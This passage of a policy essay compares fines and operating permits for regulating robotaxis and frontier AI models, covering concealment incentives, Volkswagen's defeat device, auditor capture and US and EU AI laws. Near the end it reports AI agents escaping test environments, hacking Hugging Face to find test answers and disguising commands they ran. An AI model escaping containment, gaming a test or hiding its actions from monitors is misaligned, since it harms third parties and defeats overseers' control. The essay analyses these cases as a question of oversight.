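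The parties in Austin also disagreed about what would count as success. The district wanted a guarantee that Waymo's cars would obey the law, which no amount of testing can provide. Waymo compared its cars with human drivers, and its Safety Board looked at how often people pass school buses before deciding on the recall. So many people in Austin break the law that a company could meet that standard and still break it regularly. The DMV requires cars to respond "safely" to construction zones but doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate.

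The DMV could make its decision less arbitrary by publishing an acceptable failure rate and a test before Waymo submits its evidence. Waymo has recordings from its own cars, so it could run the new software on the situations that led to all 16 incursions described in its recall report and the DMV's order. Handling those situations should be a minimum, because engineers can adjust software until it passes known cases. The DMV could then have the state's highway agency set up closures that Waymo has not seen, and send cars through them with a specialist at the wheel and the usual remote workers on call.

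## Which method gives more reason to hide violations?

A regulator needs the developer's recordings to check whether a repair has worked, but a developer that expects to be penalized for what they show would rather withhold them. Fines and permit restrictions both create this problem because regulators can impose them only for violations they learn about, so a developer can avoid them either by improving its system or by making violations harder to detect.

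### Paying to avoid detection

In Becker's model, the state sets the chance of conviction through its spending on police and courts. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, also let offenders spend money to lower their chance of getting caught. He found that the state should not necessarily set fines as high as it can, because this spending is itself a cost.

The fault in the earlier examples causes 10,000 illegal turns a year and costs $2 million to repair. The authorities detect a tenth of the turns. Suppose the developer could halve the detection rate by spending $500,000 a year. It might do this lawfully, by contesting every data request and routing its cars away from streets where police often wait, or unlawfully, by deleting recordings.

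| Fine per turn | Yearly cost of paying the fines | Yearly cost of hiding, including remaining fines | Cheapest choice over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $500,000 | $750,000 | Pay |
| $2,000 | $2 million | $1.5 million | Hide |
| $2,900 | $2.9 million | $1.95 million | Hide |
| $3,500 | $3.5 million | $2.25 million | Repair for $2 million |

If hiding violations were impossible, any fine above $2,000 would make the repair worthwhile. When developers can hide them, the fine has to exceed $3,000, because hiding is the cheapest choice for fines between $1,000 and $3,000. If hiding cost only $50,000 a year, it would be the cheapest choice for fines from $100 to $3,900. Rules that make hiding more expensive, such as a duty to preserve recordings, can therefore encourage repairs as much as a higher fine does.

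Hiding has one disadvantage for the developer, who has to pay for it every year. In the $500,000 example, a developer that expected to keep the software for two years would never hide violations. It would pay fines below $1,000 and make the repair if they were higher.

### Choosing not to look

A company can also protect itself by not looking for violations. Arlen (1994) developed this argument for crimes by employees in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, and Arlen and Kraakman (1997) illustrate it in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* with a company deciding whether to monitor its staff. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities detect each offense with a probability of 20 percent, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the evidence the company gathers raises the detection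 probability to 50 percent, so it expects to pay one and a half fines.

Monitoring would prevent two offenses but increase the company's expected fines by half, not counting the cost of the monitoring. A larger fine would widen the gap between what the company expects to pay in fines with monitoring and without it. Companies that keep good records do face this risk. Arlen and Kraakman mention Princeton Newport, a securities firm whose own taped telephone calls gave the government evidence of alleged wrongdoing.

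Even when monitoring does reduce a company's fines, the saving may be too small an incentive to monitor. In another of their examples, monitoring cuts the offenses from five to two and raises the detection probability to a third. Society avoids the harm from three offenses, while the company saves only a third of one fine. If the fine is three times the harm, following the rule of dividing harm by detection probability, the company gains only a third of what society does. The fine would have to triple to close this gap, which would make it much too high for other purposes, such as influencing how large a business the company chooses to run.

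If monitoring makes violations two and a half times as likely to be detected, it lowers expected fines only if it prevents more than 60 percent of violations. Few companies could prevent that many by watching their employees, but a developer can prevent nearly all the future violations from a software fault with a single repair. The repair can't undo past violations, though, and a search of last year's recordings might document thousands of illegal turns.

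The state could set lower fines for companies that monitor themselves. Suppose each offense in the original example does $100,000 of harm. Dividing that harm by the probability of detection gives a fine of $500,000 per detected offense for a company that doesn't monitor and $200,000 for one that does. The company then expects to pay a total of $500,000 without monitoring and $300,000 with it. The $200,000 difference equals the harm that monitoring prevents, so the company will monitor if monitoring costs less than that.

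Arlen and Kraakman prefer a version with explicit duties to monitor, investigate and report. A company that neglects these duties pays a high penalty, while one that fulfills them still pays a penalty equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. Courts would sometimes misjudge how much monitoring is enough, but Arlen and Kraakman argue that even a badly specified duty would produce some monitoring, whereas an ordinary fine might produce none.

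### A discount for reporting

A developer *self-reports* when it discloses its own violation before the authorities discover it. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed how a state can encourage self-reporting without weakening deterrence.

Suppose a developer that says nothing faces a 20 percent chance of a $1 million fine, an expected penalty of $200,000. The state offers a fine of $199,000 to any developer that reports. Reporting is now slightly cheaper than silence, so the developer reports. But a violation still costs it almost as much as before, so it has almost as much reason to avoid one. The authorities save the cost of detecting violations that developers report, and developers face a certain fine instead of the risk of a larger one. Early reports of software faults can also lead to earlier repairs.

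The calculation assumes that the state knows the chance of detection, but a developer often knows more about each violation than the state. Suppose half its violations happen on busy streets, where the authorities have a 35 percent chance of finding out, and half on empty streets, where the chance is 5 percent, so the average is still 20 percent. The developer will report the violations on busy streets and pay the $199,000 fine, because hiding one would cost $350,000 on average. It will hide those on empty streets, because hiding one costs only $50,000 on average.

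Its average expected penalty falls from $200,000 to about $125,000. The discount has weakened deterrence and prompted reports of only the violations that were most likely to be discovered anyway. Cutting the fine for reported violations to just under $50,000 would get the rest reported but weaken deterrence further. The state could instead raise the fine for unreported violations to $4 million, making the expected penalty for silence at least $200,000 even on an empty street. The $199,000 offer would then be enough to get every violation reported, though a legislature might balk at a $4 million fine for an illegal turn.

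### When a report could cost the permit

The same reasoning applies to permits, but the sums are larger and the regulator has less freedom to offer a discount. Suppose a suspension would cost the developer $15 million. If the developer reports a serious violation, the regulator has a 30 percent chance of suspending the permit, so the expected loss is $4.5 million. If the developer hides the violation, the regulator has a 20 percent chance of finding out and then always suspends the permit, so the expected loss is $3 million, which is $1.5 million less than for reporting.

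An extra penalty for concealment, X, makes reporting cheaper once

0.2 × ($15 million + X) > $4.5 million,

which requires X to exceed $7.5 million. The regulator could also change one of the other numbers.

| What the regulator changes | Point at which reporting becomes cheaper |
|---|---|
| Extra penalty for concealment | Above $7.5 million |
| Chance of finding a hidden violation | Above 30% |
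| Chance of suspension after a report | Below 20% |
| Length of suspension after a report | Under 20 days instead of 30 |

A regulator could impose the extra penalty without the power to fine. If a suspension costs the developer $500,000 a day, the regulator could suspend it for more than 45 days instead of 30 if it hid a violation. Cruise paid California's utilities commission $112,500 for withholding details of its crash, which is 1.5 percent of the $7.5 million in the example.

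Fines can give developers an even stronger reason to hide violations if the state charges as much for a turn in the developer's own records as for one that an officer happened to see. The legislature can easily fix this by setting a lower fine for reported turns, and honoring that lower fine puts nobody in danger.

A permit regulator can't safely promise to overlook a developer's report that its cars drag pedestrians. The more alarming the report, the more likely the regulator is to act on it, and the more the developer gains by withholding it. A permit therefore probably gives developers more reason to hide the most dangerous faults than a well-designed fine does. Permit regulators also get much of their information from the developer, whereas a police officer can write a ticket without the developer's help.

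The regulator can narrow the gap by responding to reports with restrictions that protect the public but otherwise cost the developer little. If a developer that reported a fault promptly were barred from a few dangerous roads for 60 days, at $20,000 a day, it would lose $1.2 million for certain. That is well below the $3 million it expects to lose by hiding the fault. The regulator could reserve full suspensions for faults that no narrower restriction can contain and for developers that conceal faults.

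Heavier sanctions for deception may also give a company that is already hiding a violation more reason to continue, because admitting it would bring the extra penalty. The regulator could reduce this effect by penalizing violations confessed late more heavily than those reported promptly, but less heavily than those it discovers itself.

### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen hid violations for years under a system of government approval. A manufacturer can't sell a car in the United States without an EPA certificate covering it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Amended Complaint* (2016), the application must list any software that can change how the emission controls work and explain why it isn't a "defeat device", meaning software that weakens those controls in normal driving. The EPA therefore relied on manufacturers to describe their own software.

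According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen's engineers began work on a diesel engine for the American market in 2006. They found that they couldn't meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and still attract enough buyers, so they wrote software that recognized the government's published test routine. The cars kept within the limit during tests, but on the road they reduced their emission controls and could emit up to 40 times as much. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars with this software.

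A regulator can't assume that a company's software update is a repair. In 2012 parts of some Volkswagen cars began to fail, and engineers suspected that the strain of driving in test mode was the cause. They improved the software's ability to recognize a test, partly by having it track the angle of the steering wheel, so that the cars would spend less time in that mode. Volkswagen installed the change in existing cars and told regulators that it would improve durability and emissions.

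The official tests hadn't caught any of this. In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements from cars on the road that differed sharply from the laboratory results. Regulators in Washington and California asked increasingly specific questions, and for about 18 months Volkswagen employees gave them data and innocent explanations they knew were misleading. The company admitted the cheating in September 2015, after the agencies demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Employees kept deleting files after the admission, as Volkswagen's general counsel acknowledged in court (6abc's *Volkswagen pleads guilty in US diesel emissions scandal*).

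The EPA then refused to certify the company's 2016 diesels, which halted their sale (Congressional Research Service, 2016). Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, or about $7,300 per car. The Los Angeles Times (2017) put the total cost of the scandal, including repairs and buybacks, at about $21 billion, or nearly $36,000 per car. A sensible company would have given up a line of diesels rather than choose that outcome. The people involved presumably thought they were unlikely to be caught, or that someone else would pay if they were.

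The certificate made the deception more attractive, because an honest application would have failed. Under fines alone, Volkswagen could have sold the same cars openly and paid for the pollution. But it might well have cheated under fines too, since the software would have helped it avoid them. The case is better evidence about tests than about the choice between permits and fines. Volkswagen could cheat because it knew exactly how the test would run, and outsiders caught it by measuring emissions on the road. The settlement later required the company to test its cars on the road with the same type of equipment, and the EPA added screening for defeat devices to its compliance checks (EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*).

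### Pollution on unwatched days

People can hide violations without outright fraud when they know when the regulator will be looking. To save money, the EPA lets many air quality monitors run only one day in six, and it publishes the calendar in advance. Counties that exceed the limits face stricter rules for their factories and can lose federal money for highways. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these monitors on the days they ran and the days they didn't.

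Particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. This difference is small, about the same as between weekdays and weekends, but it exceeded 7 percent in counties where recent pollution had come close to the limit. Zou found no such difference around monitors that ran every day, and the difference disappeared after a monitor was retired, so a natural six-day cycle is a very unlikely explanation.

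Some of this avoidance was legal and looked public-spirited. On days when the monitors were running, local governments in 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10 percent more likely to issue warnings asking people to pollute less. Running a monitor every day costs about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for one day in six, and Zou estimated that the one-in-six schedule saved about $12 million a year nationally. A vehicle regulator that counts violations from recordings can prevent this kind of avoidance more cheaply, by choosing which hours to examine after they have passed.

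Missing data can be suspicious too. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tended to shut down when local governments were forecasting bad air. They examined more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters showing this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Machines break, so one gap proves little, but a regulator could check whether a developer's recordings go missing more often around hard braking or public complaints.

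### Auditors whom the polluter pays

A regulator without enough inspectors may require companies to hire outside auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants chose and paid the auditors who reported on them to the state regulator. Plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than proper pollution readings would have cost.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For a random half of the plants, they changed the audit system in several ways at once. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund. A technical agency repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

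Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit, often placing them just below it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest people.

Average pollution at the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. These had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which could include closing a plant, for readings far above the limit. The experiment is unusually good evidence that independent information makes existing sanctions work better, but it can't show which of the changes mattered most because Duflo and colleagues introduced them together.

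Random assignment may not be enough by itself. In China, the companies that run cities' pollution monitors don't choose which cities they serve, but a city can still give its monitoring company other contracts. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, finds a clear drop in air pollution around the time cities signed such contracts. Robotaxi auditors would need another safeguard, such as a ban on selling other services to the developers they audit.

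Austin's school bus cameras avoided most of these problems, because Waymo didn't own them, pay for them or decide when they were on.

### Do companies report when they get a discount?

In 1995 the EPA began offering lower penalties to companies that found, disclosed and corrected their own violations. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves under this policy if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for closer scrutiny. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning that a lower penalty is worth having only if staying silent is risky, and it means that leniency can't replace surveillance.

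The two researchers found some evidence that state laws granting immunity to companies that reported themselves encouraged disclosure, but no evidence that laws letting companies keep their internal audits secret did. In a later paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they found that companies that reported violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance. Regulators inspected these companies less often afterward, which seems to have been reasonable given this evidence. But companies chose whether to join the program, and those that did may have been planning to improve anyway.

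In American aviation, individual pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which neither licenses nor fines them and removes their names before sharing the reports. If a pilot reports within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will generally not fine them or suspend their license, even if it learns of the violation in another way. This applies only if the mistake was inadvertent and did not involve a crime or an accident, and if the pilot had no other proven violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still put the violation on record.

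NASA has received well over a million reports since 1976, though nobody knows how many accidents they have prevented. Robotaxi regulators could offer a similar scheme for near misses and minor violations. It would not have covered Cruise's crash, because the aviation scheme excludes accidents and a regulator would probably want the same exception. The aviation scheme also works partly because pilots gain little by repeating an honest mistake, whereas a developer may save money every day it delays a repair.

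### Employees who know

To hide a serious fault, a company needs many people to stay quiet. At Cruise, any of the more than 100 employees who knew about the dragging could have told the DMV.

A small chance that each employee will speak up can be enough to make hiding a violation more expensive for the company than reporting it. Suppose 100 people know about the hidden violation in the permit example, and each has an independent 0.2 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is about 18 percent. Together with the regulator's own 20 percent chance of finding out, this raises the detection probability to about 34 percent, above the 30 percent at which reporting becomes cheaper for the company. Colleagues influence one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but the example shows that the law can affect the company's choice even if it makes each employee only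 slightly likely to report.

An employee would need at least protection from dismissal. Some American laws go further. Arlen and Kraakman cite statutes that reward people for reporting insider trading or fraud against the government, and a California law that makes managers personally liable for failing to report certain dangers. If rewards grow with the size of the violation, an employee might wait for it to get worse before reporting it.

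Leniency programs mostly serve companies. The economists Angelucci and Han observe that programs for companies that report often also shield the employees involved, while programs for employees who report are rare and differ in how they treat the company's penalty. An engineer who helped hide a fault may therefore have to wait for the employer to confess. If the law protected whoever reported first, the company and the engineer would each have a reason to report before the other.

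### Safe harbors for AI developers

A safe harbor protects people from legal penalties if they meet certain conditions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend "targeted safe harbors" as part of a plan for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. These would protect good-faith safety research and auditing if auditors follow established best practices. The auditors would see confidential material, including the inside of the models and the company's records, and would keep monitoring after the first audit because AI systems change so often.

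Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid the weakness that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat. They would make auditors disclose their financial ties, stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor and look for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. They describe four levels of assurance, of which only the highest would let auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. They say that level isn't yet feasible.

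Protecting auditors solves only part of the problem, because the developer decides how much an auditor sees. Arlen's argument implies that a developer has a reason to avoid a thorough audit if regulators can punish it fully for whatever the auditor finds. Developers would also need some protection to welcome such audits, perhaps a reduced penalty for violations that they disclose and correct promptly.

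By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had given companies' environmental audits some legal privilege, according to Arlen and Kraakman, and some states gave companies full immunity for violations that they found, disclosed and corrected. Arlen and Kraakman thought full immunity went too far, because a company that pays nothing for the harm it causes will do too much of whatever causes it. Brundage and colleagues share some of this concern, since they want their safe harbors to avoid a "liability gap". A developer that reports its own violation could still pay for the harm and escape only the additional penalty meant to make up for undetected violations.

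Companies can abuse leniency even when the rules require a correction. The FAA has a program that lets airlines avoid fines by disclosing violations and fixing them. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the agency that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks in 46 planes. According to the FAA, Southwest then flew those planes on another 1,451 flights before completing the inspections, and an FAA supervisor responsible for the airline let this happen. In 2008, after the matter became public, the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million. The disclosure program had shielded the airline while it continued the violation, and the program depended on an official who was too close to the company.

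A safe harbor that reduces penalties for AI developers who report their own violations would need conditions to prevent abuse. The developer should have to stop or contain the violation at once, repair the system by a deadline and allow independent testing of the repair. It should not get a second reduction for the same fault, because it could then keep reporting the fault without fixing it. The reduction should also be unavailable once a regulator or journalist has started asking about the problem.

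A deadline for prompt reporting has to run from the moment the developer learns of the violation, so it would never start for a developer that never examines its recordings. Regulators could deal with this by requiring regular searches and counting the deadline from the day a competent search would have found the violation.

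## AI models that need no operating permit

California requires robotaxi companies to get permission before their cars carry passengers, but most governments still let companies release new AI models without asking first. OpenAI, for example, didn't need anyone's permission to put the chatbot ChatGPT online in November 2022. These governments therefore have no permit to suspend when citizens complain about a model. China is the main exception, since companies there generally have to pass a security assessment and register a chatbot with the internet regulator before offering it to the public.

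Part of the comparison between fines and permits still applies. A chatbot's developer usually runs the model on computers it controls, so it can change the model for every user at once, as Waymo can with its cars. It can also keep records of what the model did. But bystanders can see a car run a red light, while usually only the user and the developer can see a conversation with a chatbot, and the user may not realize that an answer was wrong or dangerous.

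Chatbots also have no equivalent of the traffic code. A chatbot that invents a court case or gives poor medical advice may not have broken any law, so a regulator may have no violation to fine. A legislature could write rules about what models must not do, but people use the same model for homework, programming and legal questions, and covering every use would be hard. Legislatures have mostly written rules about what developers must publish and report.

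Some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model responds, and anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy. The developer can't update or withdraw those copies, so even an enormous fine won't get them repaired. When Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, Italians could still download the model behind it. A developer who wants a correction to reach every copy of such an "open-weight" model has to make it before release.

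### Three American laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and parts of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* take effect on 1 January 2027.

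Under all three laws, a large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. To count, the risk must involve the model contributing in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. New York's wording is a little stricter, because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while the other two laws require only a description of how they approach it.

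The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models too, with extra duties for the most capable ones. These are the main differences:

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 | No, but the European Commission can evaluate a model |
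| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to restrict or withdraw a model | No | No | No | Yes |

The American states require developers to report only a few kinds of incidents. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over the model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls is the only incident that counts without actual harm, and only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

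California's legislators narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. As a result, the state learns when a robotaxi gets stuck in a traffic lane but may not learn when an AI model escapes its developer's control without injuring anyone. Near misses are often the best warning of a fault, but the laws let developers decide whether to report most of them.

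The public will learn even less, because all three states exempt incident reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymous totals. Confidentiality probably makes developers more willing to report, but it also gives up the kind of publicity that seems to have made OSHA's fines more effective.

### Illinois's audits

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires outside audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An earlier version of California's bill would have required them from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but the Legislature removed the requirement.

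An Illinois auditor will check whether the developer has published what it should and followed its framework, and will assess its internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe, so a developer could follow a weak framework perfectly and still get a clean report.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois forbids the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Those rules help, but an auditor that wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Illinois requires none of the changes that together made auditors more truthful in Gujarat, such as random assignment. It gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, but the developer can make them read it on its premises and limit the notes they take.

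### A registration that looks like a permit

From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the state's costs to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact details. Neither state's law lets officials refuse or suspend this registration because a model is unsafe, so it is not an operating permit.

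The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year for a developer that never files one. The developer would also owe its share of the costs, so it would save little by not registering.

Registration can still be useful because officials will at least know whom to contact, and a legislature that later wanted a real permit could add safety conditions to the existing registration system. New York's new AI office can also write rules requiring more information, including about what happened after an incident.

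### What the fines punish

In California, a large developer can be liable for a fine on four grounds, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*:

- It fails to publish or send a required document.
- It makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following its framework.
- It fails to report a critical safety incident.
- It doesn't follow its own framework.

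New York uses the same four grounds. An earlier version of the Illinois bill, which the state Senate passed, also listed failing to have the yearly audit done. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these fines.

These laws do not penalize a developer for harm its model does. If a model helps a criminal attack a hospital's computers, the developer owes nothing under these laws for the attack itself, although victims may be able to sue under other laws. The developer could owe a fine for failing to report the attack, if it was serious enough to require reporting, or for skipping a safeguard it had promised.

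The fourth ground comes closest to punishing a failure to correct a fault. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to withdraw a model if users can easily get instructions for a biological weapon from it. If the developer learns that users can do this and leaves the model online, it has broken its own framework. But the developer wrote that commitment itself, and a more cautious legal department would have written that the company "may consider a range of measures", which is very hard to break. The laws therefore give developers some reason to promise less. Public criticism of vague frameworks gives them a reason to promise more, and so may customers who want to know what they are buying.

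The bill that New York's Legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version that replaced it has no such ban.

### Eight minutes of revenue

Fortune (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day.

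| Penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| One day without a disclosure statement in New York or Illinois | $1,000 | Half a second |
| Maximum in California, or for a first violation in the other two states | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| Maximum for a later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| New York's original maximum for a later violation | $30 million | Nearly 4 hours |
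| 3 percent of a year's revenue at this rate | $2 billion | 11 days |

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, and a $1 million fine would have increased it by less than 0.2 percent.

A company earning $185 million a day could also have paid the original, higher fines. New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and California had also started at $10 million.

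By Becker's reasoning, though, a fine multiplied by the chance of detection only has to exceed the cost of complying. Writing and publishing a framework probably costs a large developer less than $1 million, and anyone can check the developer's website for it, so a $1 million fine is probably enough to get it published.

The fine is a weaker deterrent for incident reports, because the state may never learn of an incident that the developer conceals. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, the expected value of a $1 million fine is $100,000, which a developer might accept to avoid losing a single large customer. The fine deters least when following the framework would delay a valuable product. If postponing a release by a week costs a developer $50 million, a $1 million fine won't persuade it to wait, even if the fine is certain.

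The total could grow if a court counted many violations. The three laws cap the penalty for each violation but don't specify whether a month of ignoring a safeguard is one violation or thirty. Even thirty violations would cost Anthropic at most $30 million in California, which is four hours of its revenue.

### The European Union's stronger powers

The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. The minimum ceiling of €15 million matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists what a provider can pay for, if it acts intentionally or negligently:

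- breaking the act's rules for such models;
- withholding information the Commission has requested, or supplying false or incomplete information;
- ignoring a measure the Commission has requested;
- refusing the Commission access to a model that it wants to evaluate.

The first of these reaches further than the American laws. Article 55 of the act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers of the most capable models to "assess and mitigate" risks that could affect the whole Union. The Commission can therefore fine a developer that knows about such a risk and does too little, whatever the developer's own framework promises. It considers how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, rather than fining the developer for each harmful answer, so the developer has a reason to act quickly.

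A fine capped at 3 percent of the previous year's turnover rises as a company grows, but it lags behind when the company grows quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If it had earned that much in every quarter of 2025, the maximum fine in 2026 would be $168 million, or about 22 hours of revenue at its 2026 pace. For a company whose sales had stayed level, the maximum fine would be 11 days of revenue.

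Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can also ask a developer to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, much as Ayres and Braithwaite would recommend. Of the powers in these laws, this is the closest to the California DMV's power to restrict a robotaxi permit, because it lets a government act against a model after release even though the developer needed no permit to release it.

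A robotaxi developer without a permit has no right to operate, whereas a developer that ignores a request to withdraw an AI model faces another fine of up to 3 percent under Article 101. A developer that expected to make more than that from the European market could, in principle, keep selling and pay the fine. Few large companies would try this for long, because they would be openly defying the Commission, which could find them in breach again.

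Europe also has more ways to learn about a fault. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents and "possible corrective measures" for them. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, notes that the European Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. That helps, but economists recommend going further and reducing penalties for companies that report themselves. The Commission also accepts complaints from businesses that build products on someone else's model. These businesses see how the model behaves with real customers and, unlike the developer, may gain from telling the regulator about a fault.

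### Investigations and pauses in 2026

The Commission has been able to use these powers only since 2 August 2026. An obvious case for it to consider had arisen in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026), the AI agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they looked for the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI realized that the agents were its own only after Hugging Face announced the attack.

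OpenAI later published a technical report and cooperated with an outside investigation. The American laws might not have required it to report anything, even if all three had been in force. Nobody died or was injured, and there is no sign of $1 billion in damage. Some agents disguised commands they had run, but lawyers could argue about whether this subverted OpenAI's monitoring, since OpenAI found no effect on the logs that its monitors use.

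The incident also happened during testing, so a permit required only for release would not have covered it. California's robotaxi rules avoid this gap by also requiring a permit for testing on public roads, but an AI developer's tests are supposed to stay inside its own computers.

OpenAI then paused some of its own work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, Axios reported that month. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

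OpenAI's pauses are a little like Waymo's decision to leave the freeways in April 2026, before California's DMV had ordered it to. A company with a lot to lose may stop on its own when a fault is dangerous and embarrassing enough. But OpenAI decided when each pause began and what had to change before it ended, and it had to stop again within weeks of the first pause. No American agency could withhold a permit until someone outside the company had checked the changes.

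Governments have moved more slowly. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in mid-October that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began over the summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

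The FTC has no special law on AI models, so it is using its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices, which could complement the state laws. If a developer has to publish a safety framework and then doesn't follow it, the FTC may be able to call the framework deceptive. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can put the company under an order and seek penalties for violations. The order could require outside assessments for years, somewhat like the extra monitoring that NHTSA imposed on Cruise.

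The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited by Reuters (December 2026). Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had already asked them how they test and contain their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026).

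The investigations may depend on whether the AI Act's exception for research covers such tests, as some lawyers think it does. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, had warned that companies could use this exception to comply with the letter of the act while defeating its purpose. They compare it to Japan's killing of about 330 whales a year under a rule that allowed whaling for scientific research. The comparison is harsh on AI developers, who do need to test their models before release. But it is hard to see why a test that can damage another company's computers should be exempt from regulation because it is called research.

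As of early December, neither the FTC nor the Commission had announced a fine or a restriction in these cases, so the cases don't yet show whether large European fines work better than small American ones.

### ChatGPT in Italy

An older case is a better comparison because the same regulator used both a block and a fine against the same product. On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it and didn't check users' ages. A recent bug had also shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI then made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy.

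In mid-April the Garante published a list of what OpenAI had to do, most of it due by 30 April. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. By then it had explained its use of data more clearly, given Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training, and started asking Italian users to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent.

The Garante got these changes in four weeks. ChatGPT had needed no approval to launch in Italy, but data protection law let the regulator halt it afterward. A government can therefore have much of a permit regulator's power without making every developer apply in advance.

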